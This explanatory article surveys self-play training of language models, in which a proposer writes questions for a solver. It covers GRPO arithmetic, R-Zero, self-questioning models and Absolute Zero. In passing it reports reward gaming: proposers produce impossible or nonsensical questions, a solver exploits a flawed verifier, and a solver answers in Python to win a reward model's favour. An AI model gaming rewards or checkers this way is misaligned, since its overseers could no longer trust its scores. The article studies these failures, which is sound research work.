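# Training models to write questions that expose and repair a language model's weaknesses

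## How one model's questions train another

A language model can learn from questions that another language model writes for it. One model, the proposer, writes a question, a task or a hint. A second, the solver, answers, and its answers are marked right or wrong. Training then teaches the solver to answer better and the proposer to keep finding questions the solver handles badly, and the cycle repeats. Papers also call the proposer the challenger, conjecturer, teacher or questioner, and the solver the student, prover or reasoner. Often copies of one model play both roles, or one model plays both under different prompts, and the method is then called self-play.

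This takes much more computation than training on a list of questions people have already collected, but such a list becomes less useful as the solver improves. The solver gets more and more of the questions right on every attempt, and still gets some wrong every time. Under the usual training method, neither kind of question changes the solver, as simple arithmetic shows.

### What the solver gets out of one question

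The usual method is reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The solver samples its answers, so its attempts at the same question can differ. A verifier (a program run, a proof checker, or a comparison with a reference answer) gives each answer a reward of 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and the share of right answers is the solver's pass rate on that question, p. A policy gradient step then raises or lowers the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline, so an answer whose reward equals the baseline has no effect.

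Methods differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, and proposer-solver systems typically use it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and takes their mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, so that the advantage of answer i is

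A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If the solver answers one question eight times, each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong answer gets 0. When all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. With one right answer, the mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, about 0.33. The right answer then has an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65, and each wrong answer has −0.125/0.33, or about −0.38. With four right answers, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1/2, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. The update shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones, so it requires at least one of each.

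In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) worked out the exact size of the shift. If k of G answers are right, the GRPO update equals σ(s₊ − s₋), where σ = √(k(G−k))/G is the standard deviation of the rewards, and s₊ and s₋ are the average gradient directions of the right and wrong answers. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its multiplier is σ² instead of σ.

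Here σ² is the variance of the reward, and its theoretical counterpart is called the question's learnability. A reward r that is either 0 or 1 satisfies r² = r, so the mean of r² is p, and the learnability is p − p² = p(1−p). It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and greatest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0.25. At p = 1/8 it is 7/64, about 0.11, so a question that the solver gets right half the time has about 2.3 times the learnability of one that it gets right one time in eight. Under GRPO, where the multiplier is the square root, the ratio shrinks to about 1.5. Both ratios treat the bracket as constant, but it may not be, because right and wrong answers may differ more on one question than on another.

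A question of medium difficulty can also produce a useless group by chance. The probability that all G answers agree is p^G + (1−p)^G. For eight answers, that is under 1% at p = 1/2, about 34% at p = 1/8 and 66% at p = 1/20. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, turned the same idea into a theorem and a training method. Their NeurIPS paper opens with the point above: most existing methods "provably fail to learn" from questions the model always fails or always passes. The theorem concerns the questions in between. For a small training step, the improvement in expected reward is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. When the advantage is simply reward minus mean, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality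 shows that this squared length is at most p(1−p) times a factor for how sensitive the model's answer probabilities are to its parameters. (For methods that assign credit token by token, the proof also assumes that certain products of gradients and of advantages are uncorrelated.)

This is only an upper bound, so low learnability guarantees a small improvement but high learnability doesn't guarantee a large one. In their conference abstract, Foster and colleagues refer to a proof that their method "maximises the expected improvement", which an upper bound can't show. They also point out that GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels p(1−p) out of the bound, so Bay and Yearick's formula is the better guide for GRPO.

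At each step, LILO draws four times as many questions as it needs, lets the solver attempt each one eight times, and trains on those with the highest estimated p(1−p). Across five combinations of algorithm and dataset, with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this raised final test accuracy by between 1.6 and 2.7 percentage points. It also matched the ordinary run's best score in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer training steps, though each step needs extra sampling. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhan and colleagues, who saw substantially smaller gains from questions with pass rates of 0.75 and above than from those between 0.25 and 0.75.

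However, learnability does not depend on what a question is about. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking the model whether a coin that someone has just flipped shows heads or tails. The pass rate is one half, so learnability is at its maximum, but there is nothing to learn. They also took a model that had already gone through heavy reinforcement learning and found many high-learnability questions for it in its old dataset, but training on them barely improved the model.

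### How a fixed set runs out

Selecting the best questions from a list works only while the list still has useful ones. When Foster and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of about 8,000 grade-school problems, accuracy on the training questions approached 95% and their method began to have trouble filling its batches, so they had to double the number of candidate questions. *DAPO* (2025), which presents another variant of GRPO, also reports that the number of questions answered with perfect accuracy keeps rising during training. It samples extra questions and discards those with an accuracy of 0 or 1, which keeps each batch useful but doesn't create new questions.

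In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and multiplication problems generated by a program with a difficulty setting. When they fixed the difficulty to a low range, the share of questions that the model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others eventually fell to zero, and learning stopped. With a wide fixed range, this share stayed above zero, but most questions were too easy or too hard. Raising the difficulty each time the model reached 90% accuracy at the current top level kept the share high throughout.

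Zeng and colleagues' larger experiment started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score across six benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points, while about 1,100 GPU-hours on 400 adjustable problem generators raised it by 3.37 points. The second run changed the subject matter of the questions as well as their difficulty, so the gain can't be attributed to adaptive difficulty alone. The questions also came from generators that people built by hand, not from a model. When the researchers tried having language models build the generators, they found the quality hard to maintain.

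An easier alternative to writing new questions is to reuse ones the model already answers correctly, and a trained proposer ought to beat it. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only on problems that the starting model had answered correctly eight times out of eight. Plain GRPO raised the average over eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for a 4-billion-parameter one, presumably because a problem answered correctly eight times out of eight can still have a pass rate below 1. When they replaced two of the eight answers with wrong ones that the model had produced on request, the averages rose to 31.5 and 41.2. Questions that a model already answers reliably can therefore still be useful for training, at least for small models.

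### One round of the loop

A proposer addresses the shortage by writing new questions at the difficulty the solver has currently reached. The formal descriptions in Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, and in *CompassPlay* (2026) agree on most of the steps:

1. The proposer receives a prompt, which may contain a topic, earlier questions, a document or a seed theorem, and writes a batch of candidate questions.
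2. The solver answers each question several times.
3. The verifier marks the answers, which yields an estimated pass rate for each question.
4. An admission filter decides which questions enter the solver's training data.
5. A policy gradient updates the solver on those questions, with correctness as the reward.
6. A second policy gradient updates the proposer, with a reward that usually depends on the pass rate.

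Systems can differ at almost every step. The proposer may write a question in ordinary words, a program with an input, a formal statement for a proof checker, or a hint for an existing question. The verifier can check an answer independently of both models by running a program or checking a proof. When no such check is available, some systems use the solver's most frequent answer as a pseudo-label, meaning they treat it as correct. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) explains that a solver can exploit an imperfect verifier, and that this also harms the proposer, because its reward depends on the same verifier's judgments.

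Filters range from loose to strict. *LiteResearcher* (2026), a system for training research agents, keeps any question with one to seven right answers out of eight. Yu and colleagues keep questions with pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7. Other filters act earlier, such as the "data gate" in *Survive or Collapse* (2026). The proposer writes a program and an input, a computer runs the program to obtain the true output, and the gate then admits or rejects the task before the solver trains on it.

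The two roles may also share one set of weights. This saves memory, and every update to one role also changes the other.

### What to pay the proposer for

The obvious reward for the proposer, one that rises as the solver's pass rate p falls, encourages flawed questions. This reward is highest at p = 0, and the surest way to reach p = 0 is to write a question that has no answer, makes no sense, or has a wrong answer key. The solver learns nothing from these questions, because all its advantages are zero.

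Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed this with mazes. When a program placed the walls to minimize an agent's reward, it sealed off the goal. They instead rewarded the program for regret, which they estimated as a second agent's score minus the first agent's, so the program got no reward for a maze that neither agent could solve.

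Language models show a similar tendency. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) set the proposer's reward to the negative of the solver's average score from a reward model, a network that rates answers. They needed a penalty on drifting away from the original model to stop the proposer from producing meaningless strings. The proposer's instructions also forbade requests that a language model can't carry out, but after 1,000 iterations it was asking for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank. Some runs ended in what they call "adversarial nonsense", though their example involves the solver, which had learned to answer most requests in Python, whatever the topic, because one reward model gave such answers high marks.

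To fix this, Kuba and colleagues had the original model grade each exchange for clarity and usefulness on a seven-point scale and added the grade to both players' rewards. This let them continue training more or less indefinitely. On an instruction-following benchmark, adding the grade raised the win rate against the starting model only slightly, from 40.1% to 40.6%.

A more common repair changes the reward so that it vanishes at the extremes. *CompassPlay* gives the usual form as 1 − p for questions with a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, pay a flat 1 for anything between too easy and too hard. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests a tent-shaped reward that peaks at one half. The table shows what each rule pays at five pass rates:

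| Proposer's reward | p = 0 | p = 1/8 | p = 1/2 | p = 7/8 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 1 − p | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 − p, but 0 at the extremes | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Flat 1 between the extremes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tent, 1 − 2\|p − 1/2\| | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Learnability, p(1 − p), for comparison | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 |

In the test in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, the tent reward lowered final accuracy by 2% relative to the reward it replaced, even though the tent follows learnability most closely. One experiment doesn't settle much, but this one does show a gap in the argument for rewarding learnability. Learnability bounds what the solver can gain from a given question in a single step, but it doesn't determine what kinds of question a proposer will drift towards when rewarded for learnability. The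 coin flip, with its pass rate of one half, receives some reward under every rule in the table and the maximum under the last three, and so does any question vague enough to split the solver's answers evenly.

### Alice and Bob

Researchers had met the problem of impossible tasks years earlier, and they first solved it by making the proposer do the task itself. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) trained two versions of one agent, Alice and Bob, in mazes and other simulated environments. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob must then either undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. The method needs an environment that is reversible or can be reset, but it makes every task possible, or very nearly so.

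Bob's reward is −γt_B, where t_B is the time Bob takes and γ is a scaling constant. Alice's reward is γ·max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_A is the time Alice took. If Bob fails, t_B counts as the episode's time limit minus t_A, so Alice does best by setting the simplest task that Bob can't yet complete. With a limit of 30 steps, for example, Alice gets γ(25 − 5) = 20γ for a 5-step task that Bob fails, but only γ(18 − 12) = 6γ for a 12-step task that he fails.

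Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that if neither player can gain reward by changing its behaviour alone, Bob must know the fastest route between any two states. If Bob were slow on some task, Alice could gain reward by setting it, and Bob could then gain reward by speeding up. The argument assumes finitely many states, deterministic moves, a separate table entry for each situation, and starting points that cover the whole environment. It doesn't show that training reaches such an equilibrium. In a toy corridor of 25 positions, they compared the trained Alice with one that moved at random. The random Alice helped at first but did harm later, because it never set Bob a long journey.

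*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) scaled this up to a simulated robot arm. Alice rearranges objects on a table, and the result becomes Bob's goal. Here Alice does earn her main reward, 5 points, whenever Bob fails. This is safe because Alice has already produced the goal arrangement herself, so it is reachable. After a failure, Bob also trains to imitate her movements. Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks without training on those test tasks, while models trained with hand-designed curricula never learned to lift or stack. Without the imitation, Bob failed all of the test tasks.

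Language models lose this guarantee, because a proposer can write a question without showing that it has an answer, and any answer it supplies may be wrong. *Propose, Solve, Verify* traces proposer-solver training of language models to Haluptzok and colleagues in 2023 and Zhao and colleagues in 2025. Chen and colleagues explicitly adapted the Alice-and-Bob scheme, using one model in both roles and giving it only a single prompt that named the topic. Because both roles used the same weights, they saw no reason to trust the proposer's answers over the solver's. They therefore used the majority answer for arithmetic and algebra, and for programming they had the proposer write unit tests, which are small checks that a correct program should pass.

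A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A control run that rewarded only the format of the answer reached 83% and 55%, so most of the gain on linear equations did not depend on rewarding correct answers. Over longer runs, according to Yu and colleagues, loops without outside guidance often improve early and then level off or get worse, as the models reinforce their own errors and the questions grow more alike.

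## R-Zero: questions the solver answers half the time

The easiest way to run the loop without an outside check is to judge correctness by the solver's own answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) does this for mathematics, starting from a single base model and using no human-written questions or answers. Other groups have since rerun it for longer and tried to repair it, so there is good evidence on both its gains and its failures.

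### One round of R-Zero

Two separate copies of the base model become the proposer and the solver. Each round has three stages:

1. The proposer trains for five GRPO steps while the solver stays fixed. Its prompt asks for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each question ten times. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, and p is the share of the ten answers that agree with it.
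2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. A question enters the training set only if three to seven of the answers agree with the pseudo-label.
3. The solver trains for 15 GRPO steps on these questions. An answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.

So p measures agreement among the solver's answers, and no part of the loop checks whether they are correct. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, the tent shape from the previous section. If five of the ten answers agree, the reward is 1. If seven agree, it is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as for three. If all ten agree, it is 0. p can't fall below 1/10, because the most frequent answer always agrees with itself, so a question that produces ten different answers still earns 0.2.

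A repetition penalty then lowers the reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The system groups questions with similar wording using BLEU, a score for overlap in short runs of words. It then subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in that group. For example, a question with seven agreeing answers, in a group that makes up a tenth of the batch, receives 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Negative totals count as 0.

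Suppose the solver gives one particular wrong answer to a question half the time, the right answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. In a typical sample of ten, five answers agree on the wrong value. Because agreement is one half, the proposer earns the full reward, the question passes the filter, and the wrong value becomes the label. If the solver answers in the same proportions during training, GRPO gives an advantage of +1 to the five answers that match this label and −1 to the other five, including the four right ones.

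Sampling more answers makes this worse. With ten samples, the wrong answer is the most common about 56% of the time and the right one about 30%, and nearly all the rest are ties. With a thousand samples, the wrong answer is almost always the most common.

Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also controls quality, because very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous question or an unreliable label. But the filter's upper limit discards questions on which eight or more answers agree, where the vote is usually most reliable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when a question has only two possible answers, a large enough vote is wrong whenever the solver's accuracy is below one half, and R-Zero looks for questions on which accuracy is near one half.

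*Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a filter based on the ratio of votes for the two most common answers. It could flag a close vote, such as five to four, but not an error that the solver makes consistently. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a system for questions about video, gets the true answer by running a program, so the votes can be checked against it. Majority voting would have mislabelled 52.5% of 7,420 groups of answers, and in 14.8% all eight answers were the same wrong option.

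### The argument for one half

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues defend the choice of one half with an inequality that they take from earlier work on choosing training questions:

D(S‖S*) ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²).

Here S is the current solver, S* is an optimal one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant β sets how strongly training limits changes to the solver. The right-hand side is learnability divided by a constant, so it is greatest at p = 1/2, and they conclude that questions the solver answers correctly half the time make the most efficient curriculum.

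The conclusion doesn't follow from the inequality. A lower bound on the distance at p = 1/2 doesn't show that the distance is smaller at other values of p, and a large distance from the optimum doesn't guarantee a large gain from training. Also, p in the inequality is the probability of earning the reward, which in R-Zero means matching the majority vote, so S* favours the majority answer whether or not it is right.

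There is a problem with the inequality itself, too. Under the usual definition, S* maximizes the expected reward minus β times its divergence from S. Its probability for each answer is then proportional to the current probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and the divergence is exactly

ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β.

For large β, the exact divergence is close to the supposed lower bound, p(1 − p)/(2β²). But R-Zero gives its own divergence penalty a weight of 0.01. With β = 0.01 and p = 1/2, the exact divergence is about 49, while the supposed bound is 1,250. At this β, the divergence peaks at a pass rate of about 1%, so the support for a pass rate of one half comes from experiments.

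### What training on these questions gained

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, open-weight models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives average scores, after three rounds, on seven mathematics benchmarks and three general ones. The middle column shows results for a solver trained on questions from a proposer that received no training.

| Model and benchmarks | Before training | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
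|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| 8B, mathematics | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| 4B, general | 26.34 | 28.52 | 31.15 |
| 8B, general | 31.98 | 31.29 | 34.50 |

Training the proposer accounts for 4.92 of the 7.36 points the 4B model gained in mathematics, but only 1.62 of the 5.08 points the 8B model gained. The tables give no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of 1.62 points would appear again in a second run.

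The published figures are also inconsistent. In the abstract, Huang and colleagues report that the 4B model gained 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 on the general benchmarks, but the gains calculated from the tables are 7.36 and 4.81. In the text, they report that the 8B model's mathematics average rose from 49.18 to 54.69, but the table shows a rise from 48.64 to 53.72. One table lists the untrained 4B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, as 50.58 and another lists it as 37.38, though both list 55.47 for the trained model.

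The measured gain depends on the starting score as well as the final one. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero on the 4B model in *Questioning the Questions*, using the same seven mathematics benchmarks but a different judge of answers. The model scored 46.17 before training and 49.10 at its peak. That peak is close to the original result, but the gain of 2.93 points is less than half the original gain.

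Huang and colleagues also tested the 4B model with parts of the system removed one at a time. The full system averaged 49.07 on mathematics. Without the repetition penalty, the average was 45.76, barely above the result with an untrained proposer. Without the filter, it was 47.35, and the general average fell from 31.15 to 26.69, close to the model's starting score. When the proposer and solver shared one set of weights, the mathematics average peaked at 47.31 after the first round and then declined.

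### Harder questions, worse labels

To measure how often the votes were right, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. By this standard, the pseudo-labels were correct for 79% of the first set, 69% of the second and 63% of the third. The questions had also become harder. The solver saved after the first round answered 59% of the first set correctly and 47% of the third.

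A separate check using Google's Gemini as the answer key gave lower figures for the 4B model: 71.0%, 56.2%, 48.8% and 42.2% over four rounds. The figures depend on the answer key, but both series fall. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a similar drop, from 72% to 61% over three rounds, in VisPlay, a related system for questions about images.

Benchmark scores eventually fall as well, and they fall later in larger models. A 0.6B model peaked after one round, a 1.7B model after two and the 4B model after three. In the fourth round the 4B model's score dropped from 49.07 to 46.52, still above its starting point. When Li and colleagues continued to ten rounds, it dropped to 34.60, far below the untrained model's 46.17.

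False labels alone don't explain when the decline begins. The smallest model started to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were correct, but the 4B model kept improving until only 48.8% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on a model's own output also reduces variety and amplifies its biases.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer OpenAI model, judge whether 200 questions from each round were valid, meaning that they made sense and had a definite answer. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's filter, only 27.64% were valid. The filter was making the problem worse, presumably because it selects questions that split the solver's answers, and questions with a missing condition tend to do that.

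They then tested whether invalid questions harm the solver. They built two training sets of 1,273 questions, identical except that GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the 507 invalid questions in one of them. The solver scored 49.91 after training on the repaired set and 46.54 after training on the other. This is good evidence that invalid questions contribute to the decline, although a much stronger model may also improve questions in other ways when it repairs them.

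The proposer also repeated itself in ways that the penalty missed. Three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. Because the wording and numbers varied, BLEU split the largest type into 22 groups, so each question received only a small penalty. *R-Diverse* (2026) adds that the penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat old ones in later rounds. Yu and colleagues saw the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions fall by almost half in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but only as the questions became much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs whatever they ask.

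Li and colleagues' repair, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, using 1,943 examples annotated by GPT-5.6-Sol. The proposer then earns its difficulty reward only for questions that the solver accepts as valid and that a frozen copy of the base model doesn't identify as repeats. After ten rounds, the 4B model scored 51.92, its highest result. R-Quest still trains on majority votes, which in the tenth round were correct on only 54.69% of the valid questions sampled, compared with 2.06% in plain R-Zero.

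### How a solver can learn from wrong votes

A solver can improve even when nearly half its labels are wrong, although theory for a single question suggests that it shouldn't. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that repeated training on majority votes drives the solver towards the answer that was most likely at the start, until it gives no other. The proof assumes finitely many possible answers, each with a nonzero initial probability, and a single most likely one. It also uses average rewards in place of sampled ones. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result and describes the outcome as reward hacking when the initially most likely answer is wrong.

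GRPO can speed this up. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that the penalty for a minority answer grows as more of the other answers agree. When nine answers out of ten agree, each of the nine gets an advantage of about +0.33 and the tenth gets −3, even if the tenth is right.

These results treat each question in isolation, but a real update sums the gradients of many questions and changes weights they all share. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured the effect in the first training batch of the 4B model, where the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions. The combined update from majority votes still raised the expected true reward on 82% of those questions, because the other questions in the batch had far more influence on each question than its own false label did.

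They argue that the effect of the errors depends on whether they push the weights in a common direction. They tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model by corrupting correct labels and comparing the resulting updates with the update from the correct labels. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the expected direction unchanged. When they flipped the same share by a rule that rewarded short wrong answers and penalized long right ones, the cosine between the two directions fell to 0.29, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Larger batches average out the random errors but not the systematic ones.

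Training on true answers produces a better solver than training on votes, even when votes give nearly the right direction at each step. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and took the most common answer. The accuracy of that answer rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with training on votes, and to 0.845 with training on true answers.

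Wilson and colleagues also used questions from a fixed, varied dataset. A proposer that writes many variants of a few question types could easily produce errors that share a direction, especially when it is rewarded for questions that confuse the solver. Such errors would be consistent with both R-Zero's early gains and its later collapse, but Wilson and colleagues didn't measure errors inside a proposer-solver loop.

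### Self-Questioning Language Models

Like R-Zero, the self-questioning system of Chen and colleagues from the previous section trains on majority votes. Its solver answers each question only four times, and its proposer earns the same reward for every question, except 0 when all four answers agree or all four differ. The earlier example of a popular wrong answer would therefore earn full reward here too.

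The published samples include a small example of the problem. At step 20 the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated the division as roughly 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235 instead of about 235.7. If most of its answers contained the same error, training would reinforce it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no way to correct an error the model makes consistently.

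They also tried never updating the proposer. The solver still reached 93.4% on three-digit multiplication and 56.3% on linear equations, so most of the gains reported earlier, to about 95% and 60%, didn't require training the proposer. Training it mattered more on programming problems, where unit tests replaced the vote. Accuracy there rose from 32.0% to 34.3% with a fixed proposer and to 39.1% with one updated every five steps. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of one to three points. All of these figures use the best test score reached during 100 steps, which somewhat inflates the results for every version.

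### Bringing in outside answers

One response to false labels is to mix in some true ones. Yu and colleagues' system, R-Few, keeps R-Zero's reward but draws on a small sample of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 question-answer pairs from the web. The proposer sees between zero and five of these examples in its prompt, and the solver trains on them alongside the generated questions. Averages over nine benchmarks were as follows:

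| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The human examples kept question length and variety steady. Generated questions still take their labels from votes, so R-Few trains on some false labels, though they make up a smaller share of the data. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the 5% sample alone, so it does not show how much the loop adds. When Yu and colleagues left the proposer untrained, the 8B model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0, close to the 67.6 that R-Zero reached with a trained proposer and no human examples.

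Another approach is to choose the answer before writing the question. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that answer questions by using a search engine. The proposer receives an answer from a public training set, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that should lead to it. The solver then tries the question without searching, using the documents that the proposer found. The question enters training only if the solver reaches the chosen answer. During training, the solver has to find the information itself.

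This check makes it safer to use the failure rate, 1 − p, as the proposer's reward, since a question with a wrong answer key is unlikely to pass. The check can still let through a question that makes sense only alongside the proposer's documents. For example, if the proposer has found five biographies, it can ask who was born earliest. The solver can answer this from the five documents but not by searching the whole web. To filter out such questions, Lu and colleagues mix unrelated documents into the check, and adding four worked best.

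With the full method, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 49.5. Training only the solver gave 44.2, and training only the proposer gave 41.7. Removing the document check lowered accuracy from 60.0 to 49.5 on the three simpler benchmarks and from 41.6 to 36.7 on the four that require combining several facts. However, the method needs a supply of answers and documents to look them up in, and a language model still decides whether two answers match.

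Human-labelled data can also be used after R-Zero. Huang and colleagues took solvers from successive rounds of R-Zero and trained them on a public set of labelled mathematics problems. For the 8B model, training on the labelled problems alone gave an average score of 53.15, and three rounds of R-Zero beforehand raised this to 56.84. The runs with R-Zero had more training in total, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. For the 4B model, the labelled problems alone gave 48.99, about the same as R-Zero alone. Two rounds of R-Zero beforehand raised this to 51.34, but three rounds raised it to only 49.62, even though the third round had slightly improved the solver's score before labelled training.

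## Absolute Zero: programming tasks checked by running them

R-Zero's majority votes can turn the solver's own errors into labels. When a question asks what a program returns, running the program gives a more reliable answer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train a single model that both writes short Python programs and answers questions about them. The only example the model starts with is a trivial program that returns its own input.

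### One program, three tasks

Every task is built around a program, an input and an output. Take this program:

```python
def f(xs):
    odd = [x for x in xs if x % 2 == 1]
    return sum(odd) * len(xs)
```

It adds the odd numbers in a list and multiplies the total by the list's length. For the input [3, 4, 5], it returns (3 + 5) × 3 = 24.

In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input [3, 4, 5] and must predict the output, 24.

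In an abduction task, the solver gets the program and the output 24 and must find an input that produces it. Several inputs can work. For example, [5, 7] also does, because 12 × 2 = 24. The checker therefore runs the program on the solver's input and checks only whether the output is 24.

In an induction task, the solver must write the program itself. The proposer takes a program from an earlier task and writes ten inputs for it, along with a short message about what it does, and Python computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and five of the input-output pairs, and its program must also work on the other five. Suppose the visible pairs include [1] → 1, [2] → 0 and [1, 3] → 8. A program that multiplies the sum of the odd numbers by how many odd numbers there are fits all three, but it fails on a hidden input of [3, 4, 5], where it returns 16 instead of 24.

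Every task is again guaranteed to have a solution, as Alice's tasks for Bob were. The proposer's input solves the abduction task, the original program solves the induction task, and running the program gives the answer to the deduction task, so no model has to supply the answers or vote on them.

### The checks on a proposed task

A proposed program must pass three checks. It has to run on its input without an error and return something. It can't use certain modules, including those for random numbers, dates and running other programs. It also has to return the same result when the system calls it twice on the same input.

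Two calls can't prove that a program always gives the same result. In the published code, both calls also run in one Python process. Python can order a set of words differently each time it starts, so a program that turns such a set into a list can return the same list twice in one process and a different list in the next.

Every task that passes these validity checks goes into a store of past tasks, even if it was too easy or too hard to earn the proposer any reward. When the proposer writes a new deduction or abduction task, its prompt contains six tasks from the store and an instruction to write something different.

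### How both roles learn

The solver attempts each new task eight times, which gives an estimate of its pass rate p. The proposer earns 1 − p, or 0 if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. The formula seems to favour tasks with p just above zero, but on very hard tasks all eight attempts usually fail and the proposer gets nothing. If p is the true pass rate, the chance of eight failures is (1 − p)⁸, so the expected reward is

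(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

This is about 0.47 at p = 0.1, peaks at about 0.65 near p = 0.26, and falls to 0.50 at p = 0.5, so the rule favours tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four. The tent-shaped reward peaks at p = 0.5 instead, and it did slightly worse when *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* tested it in this system.

An invalid proposal counts as a formatting error and earns −1. The solver earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format.

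Both roles share one set of weights, and each update trains both. Each of the six combinations of role and task type contributes 64 samples to every training step. For each sample, the system subtracts the mean reward of its combination from the sample's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of that combination's rewards. A solver's attempt at a deduction task, for example, is compared with its attempts at other deduction tasks.

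Under GRPO, a question that the solver always fails has no effect on its training. In Absolute Zero, a failed answer to such a question still gets a negative advantage, because the solver does better on other tasks. The resulting updates cancel out on average, since the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, but each sampled answer adds noise.

### Results in 2025

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The scores below give coding and mathematics equal weight.

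| Starting model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

Most of the gain was in mathematics, even though every training task was about a program. The 7B coding model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, while its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6.

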